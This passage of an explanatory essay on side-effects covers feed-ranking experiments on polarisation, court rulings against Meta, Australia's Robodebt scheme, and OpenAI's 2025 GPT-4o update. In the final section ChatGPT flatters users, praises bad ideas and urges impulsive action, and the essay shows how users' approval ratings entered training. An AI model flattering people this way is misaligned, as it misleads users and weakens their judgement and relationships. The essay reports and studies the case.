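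A newer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), suggests one reason. It randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study both switching the ranking off and switching it on.

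Switching the algorithmic feed off changed none of the measured political attitudes, which agrees with the Meta result. Switching it on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

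Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them and continued to see their posts after switching to the chronological feed. If so, removing the ranking is a poor way to measure its effect. A lack of data doesn't explain the null result for switching the ranking off, since that group was about three times as large as the group that switched it on. But the researchers could not randomise which feed people had chosen before the study. Those who had rejected the default ranked feed may have been more impressionable, or less used to what it shows.

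Whether a shift to the right is harmful depends on one's politics. The shift may also be unintended. Elon Musk owned X at the time, but an earlier study found that the ranking already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose with those a chronological feed would have shown the same person. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 users, mixed them together, and asked the users about every tweet. The table gives the differences between the two feeds, measured in standard deviations.

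| | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that ranking merely gives people what they want. Twitter's internal tests had shown that users spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet users said they valued the political tweets it selected less than those they would have seen without it.

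One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way, anger and hostility fell. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Even with the same tweets, breaking ties in favour of less hostile ones greatly reduced the problem.

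*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users of X. The study compared users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with users' own values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 for posts the software was more likely to promote. The gap was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

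One possible cause is how the algorithm treats replies, which is similar to Facebook's treatment of comments. In the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, and people reply to posts they object to. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. This feedback loop fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it directly, and their evidence on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

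### Changing the posts instead of the ranking rule

A chronological feed still contains hostile posts, so studying one may not isolate their effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign, without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. These made up about a tenth of what people saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

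A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the comparison group, while those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect with about three years' growth in American polarisation. The plausible range for the increase in warmth was wide, from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while reading had disappeared by the final survey.

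*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an effect of this kind lasts. For up to six months around the same election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left them unchanged for comparison. The researchers tested five rankings. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those rankings also demoted insults. The others added posts that defied political stereotypes, posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, or news from credible sources.

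Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. This effect was small but was still present after months. The rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues had found no significant change in engagement. A platform could therefore probably make its feed less hostile without losing much business, though participants in the longer study also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

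These two experiments show that the posts in a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but not that engagement ranking puts those posts there. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues did find that the ranking promoted hostility, but they studied an earlier version of the software and defined hostility differently.

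### What an experiment on users cannot see

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they measured. A tweet can make someone feel worse about the other party for a minute without changing the answer they give in a survey two months later. Party loyalty also changes more slowly than opinions about a current investigation. The 2026 review *Consensus or conflict?* found more evidence that recommendation software affects what people see than that it affects what they believe.

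But none of the field experiments can measure how ranking changes what gets posted, because they changed the feeds of only a few thousand people on platforms with many millions. No Polish party would rewrite its posts for so few people. Suppose 80 percent of a party's posts are negative, and engagement ranking raises the share to 88 percent of the party's posts that appear in people's feeds. Researchers who give some users a chronological feed will find that those users see 80 percent, and will report an effect of 8 percentage points. If the platform switched everybody to a chronological feed, the party might go back to making half of its posts negative, and the full effect would be 38 points. The experiment misses 30 of those points because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts.

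Facebook's tests before the 2018 launch had this problem too. They could measure how users responded to the new ranking, but not how publishers and parties would adapt to it, because publishers and parties had no reason to adapt until the ranking applied to everyone.

Nobody has measured how much of a ranking's effect would come from creators changing what they post. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if platforms adopt them, because creators would have a reason to write different posts. Creators might also learn to imitate the features the language model scores highly, as publishers learned to attract comments. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for every user. On average, each user reshared 1.5 fewer posts, and attention spread more evenly among the accounts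 they already followed, although engagement rose in a third of the runs. This kind of simulation shows how attention would shift, but not how creators would change their posts in response.

A platform could test this by switching whole places instead of individuals, as Google did in its routing trial. Since a party needs months to change its habits, the platform would have to switch entire countries for a long time. Facebook came close in 2018, when it planned a different mix for 11 countries, but it chose them based on their usage figures, so comparing them with other countries would not be a fair test.

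### Verdicts on feed design

American courts began to rule on feed design in 2026, in cases about children's mental health. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, had argued that the companies had designed their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. The jury found that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users "without concern for their well-being", as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) puts it, which describes indifference to harm rather than a wish to cause it. Meta disputes this finding and appealed in July.

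The day before, a jury in New Mexico had gone further and found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. It set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court (2026) had told jurors to count the violations by deciding how many minors used the platform because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The penalty was therefore for what Meta failed to tell people about its product.

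In the second, non-jury part of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid treated the harm as an externality. He compared the psychological harm Meta's platforms did to children with pollution from factories (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). A factory can pollute a river without its owner wanting to. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to help repair the damage, show warnings, and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal.

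The judge left the ranking alone. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes the judgment, points out that the judge called Meta's platforms a substantial contributing factor in the state's youth mental health crisis but granted no relief concerning the design of the company's algorithms.

Three weeks later Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion over similar claims, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. Because the two sides settled, no court had to decide in that case what Meta had intended.

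The experiments on feeds are of little use to these courts. Gauthier et al. and Stray et al. found no effect on well-being, but they studied adults and did not test endless scrolling or notifications.

Critics of the rulings object on free speech grounds. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects to get around Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects to states using nuisance law to make judges redesign services that carry speech. Biedscheid had rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state's claim was about design features and not users' content. That distinction works well for a time limit, which is the same whatever the posts say,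 but less well for ranking. The purpose of ranking software is to choose between posts, and the harm that Facebook's staff described in 2018 came from those choices.

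## Robodebt: whether a known harm is a side-effect

Between 2015 and 2019, an automated debt scheme in Australia, which the media named Robodebt, demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme's method of calculating income was inaccurate and unlawful. Government lawyers had pointed out the scheme's main flaw before anyone built it, whereas Facebook's staff described the side-effects of its 2018 ranking after the company had introduced it. Robodebt is therefore a good test of whether a harm can still count as a side-effect when the people responsible knew about it.

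### How the software calculated a debt

The scheme's purpose was to save money. In January 2015 the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had been working on a plan to search tax records for past overpayments. According to the Royal Commission's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government expected the package that included this plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the debt scheme.

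Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that somebody with no income gets help whatever they earned earlier in the year. Recipients declared their earnings to the department, and employers told the tax office how much they had paid each person and over what period, which could be the whole financial year. For years, the department had compared the two sets of records and treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely at someone's file. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could be enough to create a debt. If the recipient did not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided the total equally among the fortnights it covered and recalculated the person's benefits.

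Suppose somebody earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on benefits with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when the person earned nothing.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified version, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. With earnings of A$1,000, the benefit would be

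500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

so the software concludes that the department overpaid this person by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10 percent penalty that the scheme added, the bill comes to A$6,435. The person owes nothing.

The table compares this person with two others who also earned A$26,000 in the year and received the full benefit for the last 13 fortnights, but hid their earnings.

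| | Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | True debt | Debt by averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked only in the first half of the year | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Worked steadily all year | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked only in the second half of the year | A$2,000 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right result for a worker with steady earnings, but it wrongly bills one who honestly reported uneven earnings and undercharges the one who underreported the most. A better formula would not help, because the annual total doesn't show when people earned the money. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that assuming steady earnings is especially inappropriate for students, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

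Human Services had evidence of the problem from its own files. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The summary does not give the size of the differences, some of which may have been small.

### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed records. The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It could save the predicted sums only if staff did very little of this checking.

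Recipients instead had to find out what they had earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business or would not help. Some recipients were too embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

The department also made it hard to get help. Its designers left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online. The department sent the letters to whatever address or online account it had on record, which a former recipient might have stopped using years before. In two pilots in 2015, about 60 percent of people did not respond, far more than the department had assumed in its budget forecasts. According to an internal email from that November, Mark Withnell, the manager in charge, had said that the head of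 the department would not receive a written brief on the results.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" for people who did not provide better information, but after the pilots they had reason to expect that most people would not provide it. Responding did not always prevent averaging either. If someone logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total, the software averaged it without warning them first. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

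Human Services reported that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent an error rate. That figure probably understated the errors, because many of the debts came from averaging and could be wrong too. A Senate committee later noticed a conflict of interest in the design, because the department recovered more money the harder it was for people to prove their income.

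### The advice and the warnings

The Royal Commission could compel people to testify and hand over documents. It heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents, so the evidence about who knew what is unusually good.

In late 2014 Human Services asked the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, for its views on the plan. The department's lawyers replied that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". They could check the plan against a written standard, the Social Security Act, and they found the conflict before programmers had written the software.

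Human Services responded by changing how it described the plan. In January 2015 Withnell removed the references to "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief for ministers. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February still mentioned that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March stated that no change in the law was needed and that the department would not change how it assessed income.

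The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the government could not get the savings without averaging. It blamed Morrison for not asking why the legal advice had changed.

More warnings followed once the scheme was running:

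- In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that staff could no longer gather the information they needed to calculate a debt properly. She wrote to Campbell in January 2017.
- In December 2016, a few months after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, explained the averaging error to the minister in writing. Newspapers were already reporting false debts, and one described a young man's suicide.
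- Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017. He recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.
- In March 2017 the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled in one case that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal and did not change its method. Few people noticed, because the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind.
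- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised.

The best chance to stop the scheme early came in the first months of 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government departments, investigated it. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials sent it with a newer opinion that supported averaging, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's April report described the debts as accurate given the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

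The scheme ended because two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, went to the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second-highest law officer, advised that averaged tax data could not by themselves prove a debt. The government settled Amato's case in November, and on 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

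### Refunds, settlements and investigations

In May 2020 the government said it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. SBS News reported that about 45 percent of the people in the class action received less than A$100 in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

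These payments could not undo the worst of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts, and discussed a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the letters. It was confident that there had been others but doubted that anyone could count them reliably.

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*, the NACC at first declined to investigate. It began an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* sets out two findings of serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena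 Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

The other four, who included Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. ACOSS (2026) called the findings devastating for the victims. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC found that Morrison failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said that this cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The two inquiries disagree about him, but less than his statement suggests. The Royal Commission criticised him for failing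 to ask an obvious question, which someone can do without being corrupt.

### "Unintended consequences" as an excuse

If every debt calculated by averaging income had been correct, the government would have had its savings without the complaints, refunds or court cases. In that sense, the false debts were unintended. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that calling a harm unintended is often a poor excuse.

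Parvin and Pollock describe a conversation, based on several of their own, between a critic and an enthusiast for computerised traffic control. The enthusiast says the system could clear the road for ambulances. The critic mentions mass surveillance, hacking, and patients who would reach the hospital sooner only to wait there for hours. The enthusiast replies, "There are always unintended consequences," and considers the matter closed. But the critic could list these problems in casual conversation, so they were not hard to foresee. Parvin and Pollock think the phrase "unintended consequences" lets designers treat a predictable harm as nobody's responsibility because it lies outside their own specialism. They add that people readily take credit for unplanned effects that turn out well.

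The excuse works because "unintended" has largely replaced Merton's word, "unanticipated". Parvin and Pollock take this point from the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argued in 2015 that treating the two words as synonyms hides consequences that people did not want but expected. He also thinks the confusion is convenient for academics. If they assume that policy makers were ignorant, they only have to point out the harm, which is much easier than explaining why somebody went ahead in spite of it.

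One composite conversation doesn't show how common the excuse is, and the excuse was not the main defence of Robodebt. Ministers and officials mostly denied that there was anything to excuse, repeating that the department had not changed how it assessed income. But Parvin and Pollock's account of people who accept responsibility only for their own small area fits the two departments well. Human Services ran the scheme without resolving the legal objections. Social Services knew the law, but the Royal Commission found that Wilson avoided enquiring too closely into how the plan could work without averaging.

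Parvin and Pollock also complain that discussions of technology overemphasize intent. There are two good reasons to keep asking about it. One is that intent helps determine blame, as distinct from cause. Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, was responsible for the department that created the scheme, but the Royal Commission held that she was entitled to trust the assurance in the Cabinet proposal. It would be unfair to judge her the same way as an official who knew the assurance was false.

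The other reason is that a known harm needs a different remedy. If nobody had known that averaging was inaccurate, the remedy would have been more testing, but Human Services already had the 2014 analysis and the pilots. It lacked anyone who would pass on bad news. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that any legal advice about whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. An expert like Whiteford could then have recognised at once that the department was averaging, instead of having to guess.

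Parvin and Pollock could accept both points, since they mainly object to using "unintended" to end a discussion, and asking what people intended and knew keeps it going.

### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

The British management consultant Stafford Beer proposed ignoring stated intentions altogether. "The purpose of a system is what it does," he wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). He gives the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the parts arrived. The company may have had a system for minimizing the money tied up in spare parts, but from Beer's point of view it was a system for not supplying them.

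The maxim is useful when a system's official name doesn't describe what the system does. The government called its package "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments", from which a recipient in 2017 could have learned very little about what to expect. The description "a system for billing people who cannot prove that they owe nothing" would have been much more informative.

Read literally, however, the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does makes every regular side-effect a purpose. Ambulances burn fuel every day, but nobody runs an ambulance service to burn fuel. The maxim would also imply that the purpose of Robodebt was to lose money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million, but it then refunded A$746 million, which left it roughly half a billion dollars worse off.

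The literal reading of Beer's maxim rules out side-effects and failure, because a system always does what it does. The causal theory of function has the same problem, since it makes heating one of the functions of a warm phone. Beer admitted that his examples might be absurd and that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer". He recommended the maxim as a starting point for understanding a system.

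A weaker version avoids these problems. If the people in charge of a system know that it keeps producing some result and could stop it, they owe an explanation of why they let it continue. For Robodebt, the explanation is that officials could not stop the false debts without giving up averaging, and with it the savings. They were prepared to let recipients bear the false debts, even though these were not the scheme's purpose.

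### Four grades of foresight

"Unintended" covers too many different situations to settle who is to blame. It is clearer to sort effects into four grades:

- **Intended:** people want the effect, for its own sake or as a means to something else.
- **Foreseen and accepted:** they expect the effect and would prefer to avoid it, but go ahead anyway.
- **Foreseeable but ignored:** they do not expect it, but would have if they had asked the right people or looked at the evidence they had.
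- **Unforeseeable:** no reasonable enquiry would have revealed it.

Some of Robodebt's harm was intended in this sense, so it was not a side-effect. The designers meant to make recipients prove their income and to keep them from phoning, because both were ways to save money. This was a hardship for people who could not use an online system, whether or not they owed anything.

The false debts belong mainly in the second grade, but this depends on whose knowledge we consider. Withnell told the Royal Commission that he had understood Social Services' advice at all times. Two of his staff who worked on the idea in 2014 sincerely believed that averaging was lawful because the department had always used it. Their mistake is what Merton called "error", so their first proposal belongs in the third grade. The Royal Commission found that both later saw the legal objections.

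A person can also know about one effect of a scheme but not another. Michael Keenan, who became human services minister in December 2017, knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts, but his department told him that the legal basis was sound. He therefore accepted the inaccuracy, but did not discover the illegality, though he could have. The Royal Commission thought he had failed in his responsibility to find out.

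At first, the distress and suicides were foreseeable but ignored. Human Services used behavioural research to steer people online, but the Royal Commission found no sign that the department had considered how a sudden demand for thousands of dollars would affect people who were poor or ill. The department consulted no outside welfare groups. By July 2017, Alan Tudge, then the minister, knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families named the scheme as a factor. He had made the system easier to use, but he did not order a full review. From then on, the danger to other recipients was known, even though nobody could say which recipients would be harmed.

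Very little belongs in the fourth grade, and the best candidates are software bugs. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. These bugs may not have been predicted, but ordinary testing might well have found them. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 and had put off testing its screens with users until 2017.

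Human Services' response to successful appeals suggests that it did not intend the false debts, even though officials knew when they chose averaging that it would produce them. When the tribunal set a debt aside, the department obtained other evidence and corrected that person's record, but it went on averaging everyone else's income. It would have had no reason to correct the record if it had wanted the false debt.

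## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Robodebt's officials had received written legal advice against their method before anyone built the software. OpenAI had a less clear warning when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025. It came mainly from some expert testers, who thought the new version felt slightly off, while nearly all of the company's measurements looked good. The testers were right, because after the release ChatGPT praised bad ideas and told users they were geniuses. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means flattering users, or endorsing their opinions and actions, when an independent adviser would not.

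### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a much fuller one three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that people got by default. OpenAI wanted its personality to feel "more intuitive and effective", and engineers were also trying to improve its science, coding and memory. Events then moved quickly:

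- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending the update to users, and it finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
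- On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- The two explanations followed on 29 April and 2 May.

One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI admitted that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How users' approval entered the training

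OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several "reward signals" rate each answer, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

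The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new signal was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

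An example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose somebody shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight on approval. It starts at 0.1, and two separate changes to the training each raise it by 0.2. (The numbers are invented, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real ones.)

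| | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| With either change alone | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| With both changes | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If an engineer tested each change separately, the frank answer would still win, but with both changes together the flattering answer wins. Further training then makes the model flatter more.

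OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the flattery disappeared, which would have been a much better test. Obermeyer and colleagues did something like this when they retrained a health-care risk score on a new target. Still, the explanation fits what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about the company giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. It also fits earlier findings from human ratings, summarised in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), that people can prefer an answer that agrees with them even when it is no more truthful.

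### Why the tests came out well

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, scoring the model's answers to fixed sets of questions. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

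The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used ChatGPT. The test was hardly independent of the training, which had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, a trial that measures approval will show an improvement, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in that wrong conclusion.

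The trial probably made matters worse as well. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, and several of the best went to trial users. A version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. OpenAI had therefore selected for users' approval twice, first in training and then in choosing between the trained versions.

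That left the expert testers, who talked to the model and judged its behaviour in what staff called a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that none of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. Either way, managers gave more weight to good figures than to a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

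It is less obvious why the public complained about a version that trial users had liked. The loudest complaints may have come from an unrepresentative minority. Or people may have stopped enjoying the compliments once they learned that everybody got them. Trial users rated their own conversations, whereas after the release people could compare answers online and see that ChatGPT called all of them brilliant. In its first explanation, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and a thumbs-up records only how someone felt about one answer.

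### What flattering answers do to people

The most direct evidence on people's judgement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. It also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

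In the main experiment, 800 people each exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. The table shows how the first group's ratings differed from the second's.

| | Flattering chatbot compared with disapproving one |
| --- | --- |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
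| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's moral character | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% |

Effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people read a reply about an imaginary conflict. In one, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as machine-written is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from the effects of flattery.

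The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. The two studies addressed different questions, but the comparison suggests some of the effect Cheng and colleagues measured came from people reconsidering after criticism.

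Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect of longer use. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The difference is small, and users of the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. Feeling understood by the chatbot explained part of the difference, but only when measured relative to how understood users felt by the people around them.

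*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The flattering chatbot's one-sided choice of facts changed people's opinions, and its validation made the conversations enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore be warm without distorting people's views if it also supplied the inconvenient facts.

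All of these chatbots had instructions to flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested an ordinary one, with much more reassuring results. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices away from their initial leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, choices were no more polarised than those made without advice.

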